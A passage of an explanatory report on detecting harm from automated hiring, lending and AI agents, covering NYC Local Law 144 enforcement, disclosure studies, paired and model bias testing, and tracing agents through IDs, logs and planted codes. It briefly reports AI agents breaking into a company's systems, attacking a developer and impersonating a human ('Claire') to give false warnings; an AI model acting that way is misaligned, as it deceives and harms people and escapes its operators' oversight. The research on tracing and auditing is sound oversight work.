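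DCWP had also checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, all 32 had published audits, so neither check covered employers that had published nothing. Timko and Schmidt work for a consultancy that sells such audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but the Comptroller reported the difference between the two counts.

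Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate without a complaint, but Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows such investigations and that the department rarely conducted them. The department blamed limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted most of the recommendations, including better handling of calls, but declined to study why so few people complained.

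Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research division, and that algorithmic decisions are one of its priorities. As of November 2026, the law firm was advising companies to list their automated hiring tools before DCWP contacted them.

### What two complaints can show

Calls that never reached the right department explain only a little of why so few people complained. If real callers had the same one-in-four chance of reaching it as the test callers, two recorded complaints would suggest about eight attempts, which is still very few for a city with millions of workers.

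The shortage of notices matters more. In the example of the invented tool that wrongly rejected 10,000 people, 20% of those who suspected a wrong also suspected software, and 15 complaints reached the right office. If a notice reached only 5% of applicants and convinced all of them that software was involved, that share would rise to 24% and complaints to 18, an increase nobody would notice. The real share of screened applicants who received a notice is unknown, but a large effect would be possible only if it were far higher than the share of employers that visibly posted one.

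These complaints are also a flawed measure. DCWP handles complaints about missing audits and notices, and refers discrimination claims to the city's human rights commission. If an employer gives proper notice, publishes its audit and then wrongly rejects someone, that person has no complaint to make under Local Law 144. Valid complaints about missing notices could come only from people who were not notified, and, as in Colorado, they may not know that an employer owed them a notice.

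The same department receives many complaints under laws that cover losses people can see. DCWP's *Worker Protection Metrics* counts 2,494 complaints from workers in 2025. The Real Deal's *FARE Act generates thousands of complaints, tenant refunds in first year* (2026) is about a law on apartment brokers' fees, which tenants can see on a bill.

| Law | Typical complaint | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance contracts | A client did not pay properly | 829 in 2025 |
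| Delivery work | Low pay, or unsuitable trips | 734 in 2025 |
| Paid leave | An employer did not pay for leave or punished its use | 525 in 2025 |
| Brokers' fees | A tenant received an improper bill | More than 2,000 in the first year, including inquiries |
| Local Law 144 | An employer gave no notice or had no audit | 2 in the first two years |

These laws protect different numbers of people, so the totals aren't directly comparable. Of the 525 paid-leave complaints, 160 alleged that an employer had not paid for leave, and only 13 alleged that it had failed to provide the required notice. Even workers who know they have rights seldom complain about a missing notice. New York's two complaints are therefore weak evidence of what applicants would do if a letter told them that software had rejected them and how to challenge the decision.

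### Where people do receive notices

US credit reporting has involved notices and disputes for decades. The CFPB reported in *Key Dimensions and Processes in the U.S. Credit Reporting System* (2012) that the three largest credit bureaus received about 8 million contacts in 2011 from people disputing their records. The bureaus had files on more than 200 million people, so there was at most one contact for every 25 files. The figure doesn't show how many of the people who disputed their records had just been refused credit.

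The rate was much higher in the Federal Trade Commission's 2012 study of credit-report accuracy, in which 1,001 people went through their reports with a coach. Of these, 26% found and disputed at least one error that could matter, and the bureaus changed the reports of about four in five of those who disputed an error. The participants were volunteers with unusual help, and the study covered everything on their reports, not just one year's refusals. Still, the gap suggests that many people have errors to dispute but don't look for them or don't recognise them.

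Those disputes correct records, but they put much less pressure on the lender to change its model. The model may have worked as intended with a wrong date. If AI notices work like credit notices, they will mostly lead to corrections for individuals.

Most Europeans who have heard of their data rights have not used them, according to the European Commission's 2019 Eurobarometer survey on the GDPR. About 65% of respondents had heard of the right to see their data, and 18% said they had used it. For the right to a say in automated decisions, the figures were about 41% and 8%. The 8% figure may be too high, because respondents could easily have counted an ordinary complaint to a company. It also leaves out anyone who would have used the right if they had known that a decision was automated.

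Access rights have worked better when an organisation helped people use them. Uber drivers, backed by a union and a data-rights group, asked for the data behind their dismissals from the app. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that some of those dismissals were automated decisions and that Uber had to explain them. The drivers already knew they had lost their work and which company was responsible, so they needed the access right only to get the remaining information.

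The best evidence that notices can reduce harm comes from data breaches. When criminals steal a company's customer records, the customers have no way of knowing unless someone tells them. California began requiring companies to notify customers in 2003, and other US states followed in different years. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, used those differences to compare states before and after their laws took effect, and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by 6.1% on average.

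The study measured identity theft by people's reports to the Federal Trade Commission. If breach letters also made victims more likely to report a theft, the actual reduction in identity theft was larger than 6.1%. The study can't separate the effect of customers' precautions, such as watching their accounts more closely, from that of companies' efforts to avoid having to send embarrassing letters.

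Having to notify people may not push companies to improve their AI systems the way it pushes them to protect data. A company sends a breach letter only after something has gone wrong, so it can avoid sending one by protecting its data better. An employer that uses screening software has to notify every applicant, however well the software works. It can't avoid the notice by improving the software, only by giving the software up or arguing that the law doesn't cover it.

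### How people react when an AI identifies itself

Some New York employers gave up their AI hiring tools. One company told Wright and colleagues that it still used them, but not for jobs in the city. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* also describes employers becoming wary of them. Giving up the tools protects applicants from biased software, but it may return them to biased recruiters, and the law does not require impact ratios for human decisions.

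Companies have good reason to expect disclosure to reduce their sales. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from a chatbot or a human. When the chatbot did not disclose that it was a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers became curt and considered it less knowledgeable and less caring.

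For every 100 sales by the undisclosed chatbot, inexperienced staff made about 25 and the disclosed chatbot about 20. The calls were highly structured, so both chatbots offered essentially the same thing, and customers were reacting to learning that they were talking to a machine. Sales fell less when the disclosure came later in the call, but the EU's AI Act requires disclosure by the first interaction. The effect may be weaker now, because customers have had seven more years to get used to AI, and those in the experiment with more experience of it reacted less strongly.

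Disclosure can also reduce trust in the person or organisation using AI. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments about people and organisations such as professors, job applicants' supervisors and investment funds. Participants trusted those who disclosed using AI less than those who did not, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

Trust fell even further when someone else exposed the use of AI. That gives companies a reason to disclose, but only if exposure is likely enough. To take invented numbers, if disclosure lowered trust in a company by 10 points and exposure lowered it by 15, concealment would be better for the company unless the chance of exposure was above two-thirds. The same reasoning explains why a roofer whose AI agent writes as "Claire" might take the risk, since few homeowners will ever find out.

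Applicants can react differently when the AI gives them an opportunity. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel studied about 70,000 people applying for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. The company randomly assigned them to a human interviewer, an AI voice interviewer or a choice between the two. Of those given a choice, 78% chose the AI. People interviewed by the AI got 12% more job offers than those interviewed by a human and rated the experience about as highly. About 5% of those assigned to the AI ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI.

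This seems at odds with Pew's 2023 survey, in which most Americans did not want to apply to employers that used AI in hiring. But the two groups live in different countries, and survey respondents risk nothing by their answers, whereas an applicant who refuses an interview may miss out on a job. The AI's task also differed. Human recruiters made every hiring decision in the experiment, so it doesn't show how people would react to software that rejected them. The applicants also had something to gain from talking to the AI, while someone who answers a sales call may just want to hang up.

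### Could a notice make people complain less?

Applicants interviewed by the AI were about half as likely to report discrimination based on gender. The AI may have treated men and women more equally. But people may also be slower to see discrimination when a machine is responsible. If they are, a notice that an AI was involved would reduce the complaints it is meant to encourage.

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) reports eight studies in which participants read about companies whose hiring disadvantaged women. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm was responsible than when a person was, and less inclined to hold the company legally liable. The main reason was that they did not think an algorithm could be prejudiced.

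The participants were judging someone else's treatment, and they already knew that discrimination had occurred. A rejected applicant usually doesn't know how other applicants were treated or whether the rejection was unfair. Even so, the studies suggest that a notice could lead more people to suspect the software but make each of them less angry at the employer. In the example of 10,000 wrongful rejections, the perfect notice raised the number of useful complaints from 15 to 75. If it also cut the share who complained from 5% to 1%, the number would fall back to 15.

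A notice given before an assessment can also change how people behave. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) found that people who believed an AI was assessing them emphasised their analytical qualities and played down intuition and emotion. An applicant for a nursing job who does this could hide the qualities the employer is looking for. A notice given after the decision avoids this problem.

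### Whether disclosure can single out harmful AI

Chatbot customers and the participants in the trust experiments had no information about whether a particular AI worked well. They could respond only to the fact that AI was used, so disclosure hurt careful companies as much as careless ones. A company that spends more on testing then gains nothing extra from disclosure, and may decide it is safest to avoid AI or keep quiet about it.

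Local Law 144 tried to solve this by requiring audit results as well as notices, which in principle would let an applicant compare two employers' impact ratios and avoid the worse one. But the students could rarely find the ratios, and Wright and colleagues concluded that none of the published audits explained enough to guide an applicant. An audit might also fail to reveal the fault. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for applicants whose sex or race was missing from the data, they found that many tools with acceptable ratios could fall below 0.8. Software that misread one date format equally often for men and women of every race would have perfect ratios.

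The advantage of a compulsory notice over a voluntary one is that a company's rivals must send it too. If every large employer in a city uses screening software and discloses it, applicants can't punish one employer by going to another. That removes much of the reason to conceal the software, but also the pressure to improve it, which would again have to come from the complaints of people it treated badly.

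### The case against mandated disclosure, and the case for some of it

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two American law professors, think that laws requiring disclosure nearly always fail. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), they argue that such a law works only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it properly, and people read it, understand it and use it well. People have little time or appetite for reading and using disclosures, even when the decision is important. A notice can contain too much to absorb, and even a short one competes with all the others a person receives. Wright and colleagues cite an estimate that reading privacy policies alone would take hundreds of hours a year.

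Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that disclosure appeals to lawmakers because it looks helpful and costs the government little, so it can take the place of stronger rules. Colorado fits that description well, because it replaced a duty to prevent discrimination with a duty to send notices.

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, who also studied complaints about unpaid overtime, are more optimistic about some disclosure laws. They compared a range of laws and concluded that disclosure works when it becomes part of decisions that people and companies already make. People must receive the information when they are choosing, and act differently because of it. The company must then notice the change and have a reason to respond.

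Supporters of disclosure often cite the hygiene grades that Los Angeles restaurants display in their windows. Customers who see a "B" can go elsewhere, so a poor grade can lose a restaurant sales. An early study found that the grades reduced hospital admissions for food-related illness by 20%. However, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found the same apparent improvement in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. A large salmonella outbreak had raised admissions across southern California before the Los Angeles grades were introduced. Even a simple, well-timed notice may therefore improve health less than its supporters thought.

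The notice Colorado requires before a decision looks weak on either account. It can be a link on a careers page, it includes no rating of the software, and an applicant who dislikes the software can only give up on the job. If most large employers post a similar link, applicants will probably learn to ignore it, as they do cookie banners.

The explanation that Colorado requires after a refusal has a better chance of prompting people to act. It reaches people who already know they lost something, and it offers them a specific next step, such as correcting a fact or asking for a human review. They don't need to understand an impact ratio. The bookkeeper could see "four-year gap" in the data and recognise it as false in seconds, if the employer discloses the value and not just the category "employment history".

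Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objection about the number of notices still applies. Someone who applies for 100 jobs might get 60 such letters. If reading one and requesting the data takes 15 minutes, doing so for all 60 would take 15 hours, most of it on jobs that have already gone to someone else. Many applicants would reasonably spend that time on new applications.

The bookkeeper's reply would also have to affect the employer. One correction takes a recruiter only a few minutes, but fifty requests for human review at the same employer take up enough staff time to give it a reason to ask the vendor why the software keeps finding gaps.

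## How can these harms be found without a complaint?

Regulators, researchers and companies can look for these harms themselves by sending in matched applicants, testing models, reading deployers' records or tracing an agent's actions to its operator. Several of these methods can find harm that nobody suspected, though tracing an agent usually starts after someone has noticed a problem.

### Two applicants who differ in one trait

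A letting agent tells a Black applicant that one flat is free, and an hour later shows a white applicant three. Each applicant sees only their own visit. As *Understanding the Federal Fair Housing Testing Program* (2023) explains, the Black applicant may have no way of knowing that the information was inaccurate or that race was the reason. US housing regulators therefore use paired testing. They send two testers with similar finances who differ in one trait, such as race, and compare how the agent treats them.

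The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) published a study in 2012 of 8,047 of these tests in 28 metropolitan areas. According to HUD's *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies* (2014), renters who met an agent in person were almost always told about at least one home, so a Black renter would have had little reason to complain. But the white tester in a pair was 9 percentage points more likely than the Black tester to be the one told about more homes.

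Suppose investigators send 100 pairs of testers to a large letting agency. In 74 pairs, the agency treats both testers alike. In 18 it offers a viewing only to the white tester, and in 8 only to the Black tester. The gross measure of discrimination is 18%, and subtracting the 8% gives the net measure, 10 percentage points. HUD's researchers rely more on the net measure, because a busy agent will sometimes treat either tester worse by accident. But the net measure can hide discrimination, for example if some branches prefer white tenants and others prefer Black ones.

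Chance could still explain this result. Only the 26 pairs with different treatment help show whether race mattered, and if it made no difference, each would be like a coin toss. Twenty-six tosses come out at least as lopsided as 18 to 8 about 7.6% of the time, and researchers usually want a figure below 5%. With 200 pairs and the same shares, the split would be 36 to 16, and a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

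To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the 5% significance threshold, investigators need roughly 7.85 × *d* ÷ *g*² pairs. Here *d* is the share of pairs whose two members are treated differently and *g* is the net gap, both as fractions. If *d* is 0.26, a 10-point gap takes about 200 pairs, a 5-point gap about 820 and a 2-point gap about 5,100. Few letting agencies have enough vacancies for 5,100 pairs of visitors, so large studies pool results from many landlords and measure the gap across a whole market.

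Testers don't need permission from the firms they test. CUNY's *Testing the Market* describes how the newspaper Newsday spent three years sending trained actors with identical finances to look for homes on Long Island. Repeated tests can also show discrimination changing form. Oh and Yinger report that US real estate agents seem to have become less likely to withhold an advertised home, but more likely to steer Black and Hispanic customers toward minority neighborhoods.

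The main weakness of these tests for finding harm done by AI is that they stop before the application. HUD notes that testers can't legally put false information in a rental or loan application. Software like SafeRent's scores those applications, so the tests don't reach it.

Hiring is easier to test, because researchers have long sent employers fictitious CVs. In one experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms, applicants with distinctively white names heard back 1.6 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. Such an experiment measures the combined effect of software and recruiters, so researchers don't need to know which employers use AI, but they can't tell whether the software or the recruiters caused the gap. Bloomberg Law's *Test Used to Ensure Fair Housing Also Can Combat Hiring Bias* (2022) called the method "underutilized" by the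 agencies that police workplace discrimination.

### Sending the pairs to a model

Researchers can test a model on thousands of pairs of job candidates without visiting an office or waiting for a reply. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real entry-level jobs. The candidates in each pair differed only in name, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively white. The model answered yes or no to whether it would give the candidate a telephone interview. The table shows results for three of the models.

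| Model | Share of candidates advanced | Pairs where only the white name advanced | Pairs where only the Black name advanced | Gap in favour of white names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 points |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favoured white names. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names. A much smaller test would have detected the bias in GPT-3.5-turbo. The name changed its answer in 5.8% of pairs, so by the formula above, about 1,000 pairs would have been enough.

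The name changed GPT-5.4-mini's answer in 1,775 pairs, or 7.4%. The researchers had set the models to give the same answer to the same input every time, so these candidates apparently gained or lost an interview because of their names. The losses on each side nearly cancel out in the group average, so the model looks fair by the net measure.

The wording of the job advertisement can affect the result too. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that six models with downloadable weights gave women lower scores when the advertisement used assertive language, and that cooperative language partly reversed the effect. Most of the bias came from labels stating the candidate's race or sex outright, which real CVs often lack.

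Tests also go out of date when a developer retrains the model. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) points out that writing dozens of matched CVs for each kind of job, then repeating the work after each retraining, is too expensive for companies that release frequent updates. It proposes generating the matched CVs automatically.

An auditor can also run the test on real applicants, one decision at a time. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) changes an applicant's sex, race and age group to those of the advantaged groups, keeps the qualifications the same, and has the model score the application again. If a rejection becomes an acceptance, the model rejected the applicant because of those traits.

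Barach tried this on 14,653 census records, using a model that predicted high incomes as a stand-in for hiring software. The change reversed 8.0% of the decisions. It turned rejections into acceptances in 0.9% of all decisions, and the other reversals turned acceptances into rejections. One rejected person's score rose from 28.1 to 66.3. Barach found 55% of the people rejected because of their traits by reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest change in score, but only 6% by choosing whom to review by group membership.

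This would be useful to an employer with few reviewers, but it missed much of the disparity. Even after Barach corrected every reversed decision, the model selected women at 45% of the rate for men, because qualifications such as working hours also differed between the sexes. The audit also requires access to the scoring software, and Barach had to train a substitute because vendors' systems were not available.

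### What a test of a model misses

A model that passes such tests can still do harm once an employer uses it. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the models advanced from 13% to 91% of candidates under the same instructions. An employer with 400 applicants and five interview slots needs a ranking, and a yes-or-no test shows little about who would rank highest. The employer also chooses the settings and writes the job advertisement, and a recruiter may follow the score or ignore it. If Workday is right that each customer configures its AI features separately, a test of one employer's configuration may not apply to another's.

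Matched tests also find only the differences that someone thought to test. The bookkeeper's problem was a date format, which 24,024 pairs of names would not reveal. A tester who suspected this would find the fault within a few pairs by sending the same CV with the dates written in two ways.

### Reading the records

An inspector with access to a deployer's records can find faults without guessing them in advance, even if no one affected suspects them. Suppose an inspector picks 200 rejected job applications at random and compares each CV with what the software extracted from it. If the software misread the dates in 3% of rejected applications, the sample should include about six of these errors, and the chance of missing them all is 0.2% (0.97²⁰⁰). If it misread the dates in 0.3%, the chance of missing them all is 55%.

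Some authorities can act without a complaint. US insurance regulators can examine insurers' models, and a commissioner of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles workplace discrimination, can file a charge against an employer. The Massachusetts attorney general's case against the lender Earnest shows that records can reveal information that a refusal letter can't.

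But an inspector with access may still find little. When New York City's enforcement agency checked employers under Local Law 144, it missed most of the possible violations that the state Comptroller's staff found. Records also can't show which rejected applicants would have done the job well, so inspectors face the selective labels problem just as employers do. They can identify a misread date or a gap between groups more easily than a bad prediction about one person.

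### Registers, incident reports and insiders

A complete public register of AI systems could show inspectors where to look. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the state Comptroller found no complete inventory of the AI tools that New York City agencies use. The city relies on agencies to report their own tools, and conducts some risk assessments only when agencies volunteer. It also had no formal process for handling public concerns about AI. The city replied that its March report had documented a record number of tools. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which will evaluate the tools and handle complaints, was due by June 2026. By September the city had budgeted for six posts but announced little else.

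An agency that doesn't realise its new case-management software includes a model will leave the software off the list, and an agency that wants to avoid questions may do the same. The register also covers only city agencies. The EU's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk systems. Developers and public agencies must register in it, but most private employers that use the systems don't have to. An applicant could therefore find a tool in the database without learning which employers use it.

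Incident reporting collects accounts of harm from anyone who sees it. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) note that the company running an agent may never see its effects on outsiders, and suggest that other agents, as well as people, could file reports. They warn that false reports could overwhelm the system, and that someone who deals with an anonymous agent may have no information useful to an investigator. An incident report, like a complaint, requires someone to notice the harm, but that person can be an engineer at the vendor. Confidential reporting, as in aviation, could make companies more willing to share what they find.

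Employees may also go public. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues for protecting whistleblowers because trade secrecy keeps outsiders from examining many algorithms. Katyal describes a discrimination charge over Facebook job advertisements that employers had allegedly shown only to men. The lawyer on the case explained why it was hard to find people to bring it: "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing." An employee who could see the targeting settings would know whether the advertisements excluded women.

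### Tracing an agent to its operator

A homeowner who gets a false warning about a leaking roof from "Claire" may notice the harm but not know who is responsible. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose giving each running copy of an AI system its own identifier, like an aircraft's tail number. The ID would contain or link to information such as safety documents, past incidents and any other agents that it had started or that had started it. They give the example of scam telephone calls, which investigators could trace like this:

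1. Someone sets up an agent to run the scam, and it starts several other agents to make the calls.
2. The telephone company requires an ID from each calling agent and stores it with the record of the call.
3. A victim reports a call, and the telephone company passes the record to the police.
4. The ID identifies the company hosting the calling agent, and the police get its logs, with a warrant if necessary.
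5. The ID also leads back to the agent that started the calling agent, and so to the account of the person behind the scam.

The police might manage this without IDs by tracing internet addresses, but it would probably take longer.

The telephone company could see the ID, but only the authorities could see the user's name. Chan, Wei and colleagues compare this to a car's number plate, which anyone can read but doesn't show the driver's name. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it when someone had a legal claim.

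Activity logs would show what the agent did. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) suggests that hosting companies and the services agents use could record agents' inputs, outputs and tool use, in more detail where the risk is higher. If the electricity supplier's customer database recorded that an agent had closed J. Morgan's account, the person answering the phone would not blame a colleague. The hosting company could also monitor agents as they work and stop one that broke a clear rule, even if no outsider had noticed.

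An agent without an ID may still be traceable. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which an authorised investigator puts a distinctive code, such as "RMA-7T4Q19", in a message that the agent will read. The investigator then asks companies that host AI models to search their logs from around that time for the code, and the company that finds it can identify the account. In tests with operators who weren't trying to hide, the search found every code that reached the model.

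This method might have worked on the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, which apparently used several companies' models and read comments on GitHub. A code in one comment could have led to the operator's account with whichever company processed it. But no company was set up to answer such a request, and the method can't trace an agent whose model runs on the operator's own machine.

Large companies have the same difficulty. In 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in one of its own tests. According to Chocron and colleagues, the two companies learned whose agent it was only when their investigations were connected.

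Governments and engineers have started to work on IDs for AI agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes "traceable identity" among its principles. Cao (2026) reports in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* that China issued its first national standard for agents' "digital ID cards" in June. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. But PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the federal government has no unified way to identify agents across its own agencies. At a recent standards meeting, internet engineers were still discussing how to identify agents, and Flanagan (2026) asks in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify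 an AI Agent?* what identification would mean for the people the agents act for.

### Privacy and cost

Records of a personal agent's work could reveal a user's health, politics and spending, and governments could misuse them or thieves steal them. The researchers who propose logs answer that companies should collect less where the risk is low, and that investigators should see only the records they need. Some users need anonymity, such as an employee whose agent sends documents to a journalist. For this reason, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* does not recommend linking every agent to a legal identity, and *IDs for AI Systems* suggests limited trials, starting with agents that move money or contact people.

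A trace can also lead to the wrong person. Criminals could steal an ID, so investigators shouldn't treat one as proof on its own. Searches of logs can produce false matches too. Because ordinary processing can garble an exact code, Chocron and colleagues also tested searches for a combination of features, such as topic and tone. This search found 96.4% of the marked conversations but also matched 1.5% of the others. If 10,000 other conversations took place at the same time, about 150 of them would match. The researchers want the hosting company to run the search itself, keep unrelated conversations private and review the matches before acting.

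Detailed logs cost money to store and analyse, and many business customers don't want them. In 2024, Google kept logs for only 72 hours for customers on its "no-logging" terms. That might be enough for a homeowner who complained the same day, but not for the US Department of Education, which heard about the agents on its website a hundred days later, from outside researchers. Keeping brief records for longer, such as which account contacted which website, would cost less and intrude less on users than storing every conversation.

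### Choosing a method

| Method | What it can detect | Who must cooperate | Does it depend on notices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired testing of organisations | Different treatment because of a chosen trait | Nobody at the organisation | No |
| Matched inputs to a model | The effect of a chosen change on its output | Whoever controls access to the model | No |
| Per-decision audit | Individual decisions that a chosen trait reversed | The deployer or developer | No |
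| Inspection of records | Misread facts, gaps between groups, missing notices | The deployer, under legal compulsion | No |
| Public register | Where organisations use AI, not whether it does harm | Every organisation that has to register | No, but it is itself a form of disclosure |
| Incident reporting | Harm that a witness recognises | The witness, and someone who will investigate | Partly, if the witness is an outsider |
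| Agent IDs and logs | Which agent acted, and for whom | Hosting companies, and services that check IDs | No, but someone usually has to notice the harm |

For hiring and lending, inspection seems the most useful of these because it can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. But it is slow, and an agency can visit only a few employers a year. Matched tests of models are much cheaper, and outsiders can run them on any model open to the public. They also give more detail than the group-level audits that New York's Local Law 144 requires.

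A regulator could use the cheap tests to decide where to send inspectors. If a vendor's model scored the same CV differently depending on the date format, the regulator would need to find the employers using it. Vendors already know who their customers are, as the court-ordered notice in *Mobley* showed. A regulator with the power to demand a vendor's customer list could first inspect the employers that reject the most applicants.
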